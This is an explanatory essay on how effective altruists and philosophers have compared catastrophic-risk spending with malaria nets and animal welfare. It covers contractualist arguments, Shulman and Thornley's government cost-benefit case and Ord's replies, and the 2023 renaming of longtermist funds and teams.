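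The default settings counted only the next 1,000 years and assumed that everyone stayed on Earth. One user who tried them was surprised that campaigns for chickens came out ahead of work on AI, engineered disease and dangerous nanotechnology, though the same user regarded the figures for those risks as placeholders. A thousand years includes many generations not yet born, so if work on existential risk could rank below chicken campaigns even with those generations included, it would do worse if only present people counted.

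### Comparing people one at a time

Lifland and his critics all added up lives. Some moral theories don't allow this, and they can favour malaria nets even if future people count. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a 2023 essay from Rethink Priorities, argues that contractualism is one such theory. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to each person it affects. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets.

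The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated the theory with a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. If he were rescued, millions of viewers would miss ten minutes of the match. Contractualists would rescue Jones, because they don't add the viewers' complaints together, and no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

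Rethink Priorities applied the same comparison to donations, measuring each person's claim by how much the donation improves that person's prospects. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, each person's claim to it is tiny, however many people there are. Where the foundation works, malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3% of people a year and a net lasts about two years, so a net lowers one person's risk of death by up to 0.6 percentage points, which is 60 times as much.

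But 0.6 percentage points is also small. A forum user objected that contractualists would have to choose an expensive treatment certain to save one person over nets that could save tens of thousands. One of the essay's writers replied that they weren't trying to prove contractualism true or argue that all donations should go to nets. They thought anyone who gave such views some weight should not devote everything to reducing existential risk.

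The philosopher Emma Curran set out a harder version of the problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. Each of 100 million people has a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. Giving everyone the pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but a contractualist who looks at each person's prospects must save Arthur instead.

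Some contractualists look instead at the people who will actually be harmed, whoever they turn out to be. They can choose the pills, because about 5,000 people would otherwise die. Curran argues that this doesn't help with catastrophes, because an asteroid or a hostile AI kills everybody or nobody. Preventing such a catastrophe would mean trying to stop a single disaster that was very unlikely anyway, so each person's complaint would again be tiny.

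Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people, and a government can either make the city safe or save one dying patient. Contractualism seems to favour the patient, although most people would expect a government to deal with the volcano. Curran admits this is hard to accept, but replies that a government protects many cities from many disasters, so its whole programme will very probably save somebody. Also, evacuation plans work when a volcano erupts, whereas people trying to improve the far future may never be confident that their work will do any good.

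Her reply suggests that the scale of the decision matters. If $10 billion lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as Todd guessed, each living person would gain more than a child gains from a net. A contractualist government might then put preventing extinction ahead of nets, even though a contractualist with a small donation should not. A rescue that was certain to succeed would still take priority over both.

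### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. By the organization's own analysis, only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went into comparing projects across causes. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first round of grants came to more than $700,000. The fund uses a new model that scores each recipient by multiplying its effects in each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, by the weight a donor gives that period.

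Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for a donor who ignores animals and counts years beyond the next 500 at a tenth of full weight. The second column is for a donor with the same values who distrusts the best outcomes, and so gives steadily less weight to results in the top 2.5% of simulations and none to the top 0.1%.

| Recipient | Counting all outcomes | Distrusting the best outcomes |
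|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.21 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The first donor would give $10 million to Sentinel Bio, and the second would give it all to GiveWell. AI safety, which led Lifland's table, scores a tenth as much as biosecurity in the first column and comes last in the second. Without the best outcomes, the chance that work to prevent catastrophes does harm outweighs its remaining benefits.

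Returns diminish quickly in this model. When the first donor has $100 million to give, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million, because the best biosecurity projects get their money first and further grants there do less good.

Both donors count the far future, so neither column answers Lifland's question. But the far future needs very little weight to decide the result. The part of Sentinel Bio's score that comes from people living more than 500 years from now would exceed GiveWell's entire score if those people were given a weight of more than about 2 in 10<sup>28</sup>. When a reader asked about this, Rethink Priorities agreed that any weight meaningfully above zero could have a very large effect. Its fund therefore combines 14 sets of values, some of which give the far future no weight.

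The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, comes closer to Lifland's test. It separates years of life saved from years lived by people born later, so a donor can count only the first. Some of its sets of values also give no weight to effects after roughly 100 years.

Animal welfare receives a relatively large share of the fund. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists three reasons it doesn't receive everything: animals may matter far less than humans, animal charities can spend only a limited amount well, and preventing a catastrophe could benefit a vast number of future people. The list does not include the danger of catastrophe to people alive now. Rethink Priorities also warns that nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, disease and nuclear war, or how much particular projects reduce it. It adds that small changes in the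 division can move a large part of the money.

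## 2023: ordinary cost-benefit analysis as the case put to governments

Lifland and Rethink Priorities were comparing ways for a donor to do the most good. In his 2021 interview, Shulman had used an easier test for governments, and in 2023 he worked out that case in detail with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all.

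Their first version appeared on the EA Forum on 18 March 2023. The institute issued it as a working paper in 2024, and in September 2025 Oxford University Press published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The later text updates a few inputs but keeps the main calculation.

### Why they left the far future out

Shulman and Thornley address their advice to longtermists. They think democratic governments cannot use the best-known longtermist argument to set their budgets, because many people don't believe its main premise, that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss.

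The argument would also require too much of governments, a problem they call overshooting. With 100 trillion possible future people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation, so a government that accepted the premise would impose enormous burdens on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a slight danger, or build sealed colonies and train their residents to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Regulators might also slow research that could have cured diseases.

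Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They expect a cost-benefit test to avoid this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. Officials also know how to use such a test, since executive orders have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since Ronald Reagan's presidency. Courts have struck down rules that gave too little consideration to the results.

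They warn longtermists not to mix the two methods. Matheny did so in 2007, when he counted distant generations among those an asteroid defence would save but judged its cost by what American health programmes spend on living patients. A government that funded everything that passed this mixed test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

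1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = about 17%.

Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% a decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe before then would kill at least five people in every nine. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade. They put this at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Ord's figures don't fit this definition exactly. His estimate for AI includes disasters that many people might survive, which makes 17% too high. His estimate for pandemics is too low because it leaves out those that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.

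The package they propose would fund better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and research on AI safety. It would also fund a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network to monitor rivers and wastewater for signs of a new disease. Some of the measures against nuclear war are diplomatic and cheap, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
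|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion |
| Staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 points, and the rest is multiplication:

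0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The last line discounts the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate recommended in federal guidance, and assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and nobody becomes safer until the end of the decade. Even so, the benefits are 1.6 times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test that counted only them.

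### Which numbers carry the result

Shulman and Thornley consider those inputs deliberately cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. They also calculate the result with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%. The table applies these changes cumulatively, one at a time.

| Change | Value of American lives saved | Benefits divided by costs |
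|---|---|---|
| Cautious inputs | $0.65 trillion | 1.6 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $3.3 trillion | 8 |
| $11.8 million per life instead of $7 million | $5.5 trillion | 14 |
| 3% discount rate instead of 7% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The last two changes come from official guidance and together multiply the ratio by about 2.5. The first change, which multiplies it by five, is based on the judgement of two people.

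Even the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in whatever people are now unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. This thought experiment makes the estimate easier to grasp but adds no evidence for it. A forum reader who otherwise liked the paper thought this part most needed more work.

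The 17% isn't part of the multiplication, but it limits how much the package could achieve. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's 1.85% risk, while 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. If the true risk this decade were only 0.2%, a 0.1-point reduction would halve it and a 0.5-point reduction would be impossible. Shulman and Thornley admit that the risk from AI and engineered disease may peak after 2035, though rapid AI progress since then has made a late peak for AI look less likely.

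With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points. With the more favourable values for lives and discounting, 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000, is enough. Someone who thinks the 0.5-point estimate is ten times too high could still support the package using the more favourable values.

The high threshold for a catastrophe also helps the case for the package. The calculation credits each catastrophe prevented with the minimum number of deaths, so if Shulman and Thornley had set the threshold at 1 billion deaths and changed nothing else, the benefits would have been only a fifth as large. More events would count as catastrophes at the lower threshold, so the package might prevent more of them, but Thornley told a reader he wasn't sure the benefits would still exceed the costs. He and Shulman chose 5 billion because they thought catastrophes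 of that size were enough to justify the package on their own.

Counting years of life brings the benefit closer to the cost. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the cautious estimate of a 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older benchmark of $50,000, which American analysts still often cite, it is worth less than the package costs.

None of this answers Lifland's question about donors. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide at a cost of up to $80,000 each, and reducing it by 0.5 points lowers that to at most $16,000. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,500. One commenter welcomed the paper as an answer to what governments should do, but noted that it contained little about the best cause for an individual who counts only the present generation.

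### How much more a strong longtermist government would achieve

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government that did only what the cost-benefit test allows would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that followed strong longtermism. Many longtermists give high priority to work on AI safety and pandemics, which also saves the lives of present people cheaply enough to pass the test.

They add that extra spending soon achieves less, partly because each precaution leaves less risk for the others to reduce. Suppose that over a decade there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, making the total risk 1%. If safer research halved the first chance and an observatory halved the second, either alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point. Once one was in place,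 adding the other would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

The example shows why a second programme prevents less than the first, but "almost as much" remains a rough judgement. Shulman and Thornley place various projects on a graph to illustrate the overlap, but say the exact positions are provisional. Their claim is also easier to accept as a comparison of risks than as a comparison of what a strong longtermist thinks is at stake. With 100 trillion possible future people, the last quarter of a percentage point is still worth 250 billion lives, which a strong longtermist would hardly call small.

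AI could also be an exception. The package funds safety research, whereas the burdens a strong longtermist government would impose include slowing down dangerous technology. If delaying AI is one of the most effective ways to prevent an existential catastrophe, the cost-benefit policy and the strong longtermist one could differ greatly. Bostrom later calculated that people who count only those now alive may want a much shorter delay than a longtermist would.

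The two policies would also treat nuclear war differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save present lives but a less efficient way to protect the far future, so a strong longtermist government would probably move some of its funding for that work to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

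Another chapter in the same book gives a reason to doubt that difference. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Summary thread*, explain that preventing extinction is a more cost-effective way to help future people than preventing a smaller catastrophe only if the population would partly recover from the smaller one. Most of the population models they examined don't guarantee any recovery. If a war killed five people in nine and the population never recovered from that lower level, five-ninths of all future people would be lost too. A 5% chance of such a war would then mean an expected loss of 2.8% of future lives, far more than Ord's 0.1% suggests. A longtermist would therefore have nearly as much reason as anyone else to try to prevent it.

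### What citizens would pay for people not yet born

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that would help the far future while doing little for people now alive. Their main example is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Such projects fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because they would save very few people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley would still have governments fund measures that mainly benefit future generations, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had argued in 2017 that cost-benefit tests should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as protecting wilderness they will never visit. Shulman and Thornley call this "altruistic willingness to pay". Counting it has some precedent in American government. When the Justice Department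 assessed a rule on access to buildings for disabled people, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay even a few pennies each.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. The two philosophers think this is enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists could argue for their view in public, and the budget would rise as they persuaded people.

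One standard objection is that officials who count people's concern for the benefits others receive should also count their concern for the costs others bear. A taxpayer who is glad that her neighbour benefits is presumably also sorry that her neighbour has to pay, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people won't pay for the refuges, so there is no matching cost. That is right as long as the government doesn't borrow the money.

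They then ask longtermists to promise to push in politics only for policies that pass the cost-benefit test once it includes altruistic willingness to pay. Longtermists should keep to this in private as well as in public, and should not ask for more after the government has funded everything that passes. This is partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences and partly a matter of trust, since people who suspect that longtermists would sacrifice them to the future have good reason to keep longtermists out of power.

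Shulman and Thornley compare this to a story of Parfit's, in which a driver offers a man stranded in the desert a lift to town in return for payment on arrival. Once safe, the man will have no selfish reason to pay, so he gets the lift only if the driver can see that he will keep his word. Longtermists are in a similar position, and a strong longtermist's beliefs would give her a powerful motive to break the promise later. They suggest that longtermists build a reputation for cooperation and support laws that would hold the government to the same test.

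In return, the public would get advocates it otherwise lacks. A safer world is in nearly everyone's interest, but campaigning for one takes years and brings the campaigner only a tiny share of the benefit. Longtermists are willing to do the work because they also care about future generations.

### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, replied at length in the comments under *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He liked the attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to existential risk and agreed that concern for present people could justify substantial spending, but he didn't think the draft's numbers were good enough to make that case.

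One problem was that the analysis assessed the projects as a package, while a finance ministry can fund some and refuse others. If the average project only just passes a cost-benefit test, the weaker ones must fail. Suppose AI safety, which costs $10 billion in the table, produced two-thirds of the 0.1-point reduction. It would return about 43 times its cost, while the remaining $310 billion would return only about 70 cents per dollar.

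Thornley agreed that this was important. He replied that the draft had used cautious figures throughout, and that with more reasonable ones each project might well pass a cost-benefit test. He also wrote a new paragraph giving a less conservative estimate. The chapter also defends the pandemic measures, which make up nearly all of the cost, without relying on unprecedented disasters. One estimate put the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost of about $30 billion.

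Ord also thought the argument would fail in smaller countries. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and by his recollection its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much there. Even a benefit-to-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley suggested countries could share the cost, as they had when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that if the case depends on them, longtermists have less reason to limit themselves to what the cost-benefit test allows.

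His moral objection was that many views treat extinction as especially bad without demanding extreme sacrifices. Someone moved by Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations may think it would be terrible to be the generation that ends it. Such a person wants to spend more than a cost-benefit test allows, without having to multiply the stakes by trillions of future people. Even someone who thinks all people matter equally, whenever they live, can believe in limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. Ord proposed that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of its income.

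Thornley accepted that these arguments don't overshoot. He and Shulman had aimed that objection at the argument from the number of future people. He worried that a government couldn't use the other arguments to work out how much a project must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. The reviewer who asked how much Ord wanted people to sacrifice had found the same gap in *The Precipice*. As a share of income, Ord's eventual target is about five times higher than the paper's. He had thought the two were close because $400 billion is nearly 2% of America's annual income, but that sum covers ten years.

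Ord also disliked the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He argued that voters elect representatives partly to lead them, and that many people admire the politicians who acted on moral grounds to end slavery before the public was ready. He agreed that a government couldn't carry out a wildly unpopular policy for long, but he didn't think it was undemocratic to speak up for future people. Thornley said he didn't either, but he objected to governments placing heavy burdens on citizens far beyond what they would willingly pay, which he thought was wrong as well as impractical.

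They also disagreed about persuasion. Ord thought cost-benefit arguments had some influence on civil servants who have to apply such tests, but little on politicians or voters, many of whom find the method boring or even repellent. In his experience, concern for future generations could be popular and motivating in a way that a benefit-cost ratio is not. He preferred to lead sometimes with present people and sometimes with the future.

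Thornley replied that the test was meant to decide what governments should fund, and that advocates could use other arguments to win support for projects that passed it. He saw a case for appealing to future generations if that helped. Ord said this suggested that their views were close. On this reading, longtermists can follow the chapter's advice and still talk about the far future as much as they like, provided they don't ask the government to spend more than the test allows.

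### Cost-benefit tests since 2023

Later work raised doubts about whether a cost-benefit test would keep the demands on present people small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who looks after society's welfare indefinitely and cannot stop the development of AI. Even on the low estimates of danger associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption each year to be certain of a good outcome.

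That planner counts later generations, but Shulman and Thornley's inputs lead to a similar sum even though later generations contribute little to it. On their more favourable figures, a programme that removed the entire 1.85% risk for a decade would be worth about $30 trillion, or $9,000 a year for every American, including children. Voters might find that as unacceptable as the sealed colonies. The proposed spending is small because they believe cheap precautions are available, and the test would approve much more if the only effective precautions were expensive.

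Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to costs and benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis's view that there is "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks", because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. The paper answers with Sunstein's position that when nobody can put a probability on a possible catastrophe, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and look for the cheapest way to achieve it. Shulman and Thornley do put probabilities on the catastrophes they discuss, but someone who thinks those numbers are little better than guesses could use Sunstein's argument to accept much of their package while rejecting the calculation behind it.

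Other philosophers want longtermism to have a larger place in government than Shulman and Thornley would give it. Schmidt and Barrett argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Gregory and Maheshwari reply that institutions built to protect the far future would need permanent bodies, irreversible decisions and experts voters cannot remove. They add that a country with enough of these would no longer be a democracy. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's proposal, because their test makes spending on the far future depend on what living citizens would pay for it, and a later government could repeal the test by ordinary means.

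## 2022 to 2026: how organisations changed their names and their recruiting

While Shulman and Thornley were working out what longtermists should ask of governments, the organisations that fund and recruit people to prevent catastrophes were deciding whether to keep the word "longtermism". Some had adopted it only recently. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky asked his colleague Alexander Berger to become co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and they divided its work. Berger took "Global Health and Wellbeing" and Karnofsky took "longtermism", which covered AI, pandemics and efforts to find more people who wanted to protect the long-run future.

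The label "longtermism" spread quickly in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through his Future Fund. In August, MacAskill's book came out, and Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, opened a Longtermism Fund to the public. Michael Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, recalls that Giving What We Can, where he was a researcher, wanted an option for donors who preferred larger projects that were easier to understand.

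In September, Salon (2022) warned that members of the movement were "working overtime to sell longtermism to the broader public", and advised readers to be cautious because the community cared so much about marketing and managing its brand.

### A belief or an identity

Some people inside the movement already doubted the label. In *Against “longtermist” as an identity* (13 May 2022), Lizka Vaintrob advised people who cared about the far future not to call themselves longtermists. The philosophy, which she did not dispute, rests partly on two factual claims that evidence could overturn: that the future could be enormous, and that people today can do something substantial to help. Vaintrob thought people who had made longtermism part of their identity would find it harder to notice if that happened. She imagined an American in 2012 who realises that her money does more good in poor countries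 than at home. The American wouldn't call herself a "poor-country-ist", so if the facts changed, she could change her mind without giving up an identity.

Vaintrob also worried that people who take on a group's name tend to take on its other opinions. Someone who cares about the far future and thinks engineered pandemics are the greatest danger might start calling themselves a longtermist, then come to think AI is the greatest danger only because other longtermists do. She suggested that people instead say what they believe, for example that they don't want humanity to go extinct and are trying to make extinction less likely this century.

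When Karnofsky was in charge of everything Open Philanthropy called longtermist, he was only partly convinced of the belief associated with that label. Vaintrob quotes him as between 10% and 50% convinced that ethical decisions should be dominated by ensuring that as many people as possible get to exist.

Several readers kept the label anyway. One was so confident of longtermism's premises that he saw little value in re-examining them, and thought Vaintrob's argument would rule out almost any identity that involves beliefs. Another pointed out that he was an atheist, even though the right evidence could refute atheism too. Oliver Habryka thought "effective altruist" carried more hidden assumptions than "longtermist". Vaintrob accepted that her argument ruled out too many identities, and preferred to treat the two harms she had described as things to watch for.

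A columnist for Splice Today, a small American site, stopped calling himself a longtermist but still thought people should care about those who may live far in the future. In *Choose Your Isms Carefully* (23 November 2022), he wrote that he had been a longtermist "for about three months", after favourably reviewing MacAskill's book. The column appeared about two weeks after FTX collapsed.

### What FTX and ChatGPT changed

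The collapse of FTX exposed a fraud by the movement's best-known donor. The clearest record of the collapse's effect on funding is *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks. Without the fund, Berger's estimate of future funding for that work fell by more than half. Assuming logarithmic returns, as he did, the next dollar would therefore do more than twice as much good as before.

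By this reasoning, the scandal made reducing existential risk a better use of Open Philanthropy's money. In early 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments to this work, and it later planned to roughly double its spending on it over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. Meanwhile, it cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year.

Berger also describes damage to the movement's reputation. Open Philanthropy had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford, when FTX made money look plentiful. Critics mocked it as an "effective altruist castle", and Berger came to think he should have objected to the grant. He wanted Open Philanthropy to have "a little more independence" from a community and brand it could not control. At 80,000 Hours, FTX's collapse led to a long period of interim leadership that ended in January 2024.

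OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk since 2015, but according to Berger, the extent of public concern was a surprise. Newspapers began to discuss catastrophe from AI, legislators drafted bills, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. However, few other philanthropists had started funding work on AI risk. Berger came to expect AI to change the world more than he had thought, so he gave more weight to preventing a bad outcome.

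None of this establishes why organisations dropped the word "longtermism", and most explanations were guesses. One forum user wondered why such an obvious point about recruiting had taken so long to have any effect, and suggested inertia. Another pointed to several things that had happened at once: the Future Fund had just started, MacAskill's book came out as language models were becoming widely known, and COVID-19 had changed how people felt about pandemics. The idea cannot have come from FTX's disgrace or ChatGPT's fame, because the grantmaker who did most to argue for the change had written down her case in July 2022, before either event.

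### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist recruiting. She wrote *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) as a memo for people attending a retreat, and published it with light edits on 2 June 2023. She argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a "crux", or deciding belief, for whether a person should work on existential risk. She wanted recruiters to talk more about the risks and about technologies that might soon transform the world, and less about either belief.

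Zabel presented her argument as a continuation of Nanda's and Alexander's, which had mostly been about how to introduce newcomers to effective altruism. But she also hoped to attract people whose reasons for wanting to prevent catastrophe had nothing to do with effective altruism.

Most of Zabel's colleagues had begun as effective altruists, then met the arguments about the far future, and only then settled on existential risk. She thought they had wrongly assumed that others should take the same path. Effective altruism involves using evidence and arithmetic to help beings one may feel nothing for, and longtermism involves thinking about beings who are very far away in time and probably in space. Some capable people might politely agree with all of this and then do something they found more exciting. She also thought the word "longtermism" misled newcomers by suggesting sustainability and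 distant problems.

Zabel tested the existing approach with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone working on existential risk woke up without their memories, then saw the arguments that the danger might be close. They would want help, but she doubted that they would reinvent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to recruit people. Starting with a demanding philosophy would seem overcomplicated when they could try to convince people directly that the risk was large and near, since anyone who believed that would already have a reason to act.

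The thought experiment removes the influence of habit, which Zabel thought explained a lot. People overrate the route they took themselves. Those who had done well in a movement that values philosophy might not want an approach that needs less of it, and some of their friends and employees were attached to the old names. But recruiters who forgot everything would also lose what they had learned from experience, including which newcomers stayed.

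She thought the old approach had made sense ten years earlier, when the dangers seemed further off and so people were more likely to need a philosophical reason to care. Since then AI had advanced, more credible people had argued that it was dangerous, and COVID-19 had shown that a pandemic could disrupt life worldwide and that respected institutions could handle one badly. In 2023 she added that progress in AI had become a stronger reason than all the others.

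Zabel also felt uneasy about the honesty of inviting people to a general search for ways to do good while expecting them to end up at one particular answer. Some people were disappointed when a movement that looked like an accessible way to be a good person turned out to be elitist and far from its roots. Members also had everyday conflicts. For example, people studying whether insects can suffer want to talk freely, while someone working on policy in Washington may need to look respectable.

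The best evidence against Zabel's position was that she knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risk who had come because of existential risk alone, though she said this was less true by 2023. She thought a surprisingly large share of those doing valuable work had come through effective altruism, and many others through the rationalist community, which studies how to reason better. These were her impressions, and she gave no figures.

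Most recruits will come through effective altruism if effective altruists do most of the recruiting. If 95% of the effort went into that route and it produced 90 of every 100 recruits, the other routes would have produced ten recruits from 5% of the effort, about twice as many for the same work. Zabel had allowed for something like this and still found the share coming through effective altruism higher than she would have expected. Her evidence therefore counts in favour of that route, but nobody could say how much without knowing what each kind of recruiting had cost and how many people it had reached.

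She proposed a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years towards courses, events, books and videos about existential risk or AI safety, while keeping the route through effective altruism strong. Some of this was already happening. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) lists a 2022 grant to BlueDot Impact for courses on several of Open Philanthropy's priority causes, under the heading of effective altruism community growth.

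### The pitch that would have missed existential risk

A forum user called OllieBase thought somebody should disagree with Zabel in public, since people who hope for grants have a reason not to contradict a funder. He applied Zabel's argument to the early 2010s. He imagined that effective altruists had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people to give to some charities because they were extraordinarily effective. That claim was true and was enough to make people act, but a movement built on it might have taken much longer to discover existential risk. Nanda had raised the same worry about his own proposal.

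OllieBase then conceded that the movement's priorities hadn't changed much recently, which weakened his point. Zabel had also thought that existential risk would probably keep looking plausible enough to justify a strong focus. The objection is most persuasive if the next important problem is one that nobody has noticed yet, and that possibility is hard to assess.

Another reader shared MacAskill's concern that people recruited for existential risk alone would have no reason to switch if something better appeared, and feared that such a group would become more dogmatic. Zabel's example of how the goals might diverge was that an effective altruist could one day consider the welfare of digital minds more important than preventing AI from escaping control, and that the two aims might conflict.

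Others doubted that "existential risk" was the right replacement. One commenter thought specific fields such as AI safety and biosecurity attracted more people than any general label, especially senior professionals who had already worked in them. Another preferred "global catastrophic risk" because it avoids assumptions about humanity's distant future, and cited Shulman and Thornley in support. A third doubted that "we're all going to die" would keep people engaged for long. He compared effective altruism to religions and the civil rights movement, which had lasted because they had a developed set of ideas. He also thought somebody should try the alternative.

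### The new names of 2023

Open Philanthropy still called its portfolio "Longtermism" on 10 May 2023. By 29 September, it was advertising jobs in its "Global Catastrophic Risks" teams (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Other organisations made similar changes that year.

| What changed | Old name | New name | When | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's portfolio | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | May to September 2023 | AI and biological risks could threaten many lives in the near future |
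| Open Philanthropy's recruiting team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By September 2023 | The team wants more people who aim to prevent catastrophes |
| Giving What We Can's cause area | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | By November 2023 | Donors with different values can support the same work |
| Longview's public fund | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 | Part of the fund's transfer to Longview |

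Berger explains the first change in a footnote to his 2024 review, where he writes that these risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues". This wording adds a reason for working on the risks without withdrawing the long-term one. The recruiting team still describes its work as protecting the future of human civilisation, as well as addressing threats that could endanger billions of people. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* credits the team with more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, so how it described its purpose mattered to many other groups.

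Giving What We Can helped to create Longview's fund and wrote its public reports, then began evaluating the fund to decide whether to recommend it. To reduce this conflict of interest, Giving What We Can handed the fund over completely. Townsend told donors on 28 November that the transfer and the new name would make no material difference to the fund's grants.

At first the fund's description barely changed either. The new name no longer mentioned the long-term future, but Giving What We Can still said the fund supported organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". A later page, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, leaves the long-term future out of its summary and describes the same fund as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies".

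### Barnes's charge of deception

Barnes (2023) listed these changes in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* on 27 November and said he was mildly against them. He guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of them. He accepted that the new names would probably bring more money and people to the work, which a longtermist should welcome. But if the organisations were still motivated by longtermism, he found the change "somewhat deceptive". He thought it was wrong to win people over with one reason while privately acting on another.

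He was also disoriented by the speed of the change. A year earlier the movement had promoted longtermism loudly, and now it was almost disowning the word with little explanation. He worried that recruits who had heard only about the danger wouldn't know when to switch to other work. If the case for preventing catastrophe depends on longtermism, and longtermism turns out to be false, an impartial person should move to global health or animal welfare. Barnes added that the new names leave out some things longtermists care about, such as how good the future will be if humanity survives.

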